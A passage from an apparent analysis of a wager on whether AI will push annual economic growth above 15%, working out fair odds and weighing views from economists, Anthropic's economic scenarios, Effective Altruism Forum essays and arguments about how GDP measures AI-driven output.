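The chance of fast growth affects the odds more than everything else combined. Varying it across the range in the evidence moves the odds between 5 to 1 and 43 to 1. Replacing the 8% base rate with the 24% from the war years shortens them to about 9 to 1. The payment dates have little effect on the odds.

Setting every input to its extreme in one direction gives fair odds of about 3 to 1, and in the other direction about 92 to 1. Odds of 4 to 1 fall within this range, near the end that favours the slow side. Someone could defend those odds, but only by believing Manifold over the panel and expecting the money to be at least as useful in a boom.

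Before any correction for dates, wealth or default, each percentage point of probability changes each side's expected cash gain by $3,000. If Moll and Ho put the probability at 10% and the other three put it at 30%, each side expects to gain $30,000 in total, so both have good reason to bet.

### What economists and forecasters think of 4 to 1

The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* that he would side with Moll, though he thought neither side was bluffing. He gave no probability, but taking Moll's side at these odds makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of fast growth below about 20%.

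In *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026), which doesn't discuss this bet, an Oxford researcher called forecasts of explosive growth "an illusion, if not a delusion". He argues that AI could transform manufacturing, law and banking, but that these make up only about 20% of the economy, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by just 20%. The fast side would still win if that rise happened within one year. Spread over seven years, it would add only 2.6% a year. His argument therefore also needs a claim about how quickly firms can adopt AI.

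One of the forecasts he attacked came from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who predicted US growth of 10–15%. Growth in most of that range would lose the bet. With the population growing by 0.5% a year, total output has to rise by almost 15.6% for output per person to rise by 15%.

Anthropic's own economic model has the same difficulty. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* describes three scenarios, in which AI raises US output in 2030 by 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% compared with a world without it. Only the extreme scenario, in which AI does nearly all knowledge work and improves itself, reaches annual growth of 15%. Subtracting population growth leaves 14.4% per person, just below even the range for close calls. The article also says the economy would double every four and a half years, which implies growth of nearly 17% a year and would be enough. Anthropic does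 not present the scenario as a prediction, and its co-founder Jack Clark admitted that the figure sounded far-fetched.

*Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers the most confident support for the fast side. It gives about 60% odds to growth well above 10%, and perhaps above 100%. Even if only half of that probability fell before 2034 and above the bet's threshold, the chance would be 30%, and 4 to 1 would still be attractive after every correction above.

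Someone who reaches a figure like that by thinking about what AI will be able to do still has to ask whether GDP growth would reflect it. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that, across possible technological futures, GDP growth is only weakly related to how well off people become. The index in this bet weights each product roughly by its share of spending. If AI services account for 5% of spending and their output triples in a year, they add about 10 percentage points to growth. If their price then collapses and their share falls to 1%, another tripling adds only 2 points. If a real transformation had a one-in-four chance of missing the 15% mark for reasons like this, a 30% belief in the transformation would become a 22.5% chance of winning. That is above the 20% in the headline odds, but below the 25% that the fast side needs once it allows for the boom and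 the risk of default.
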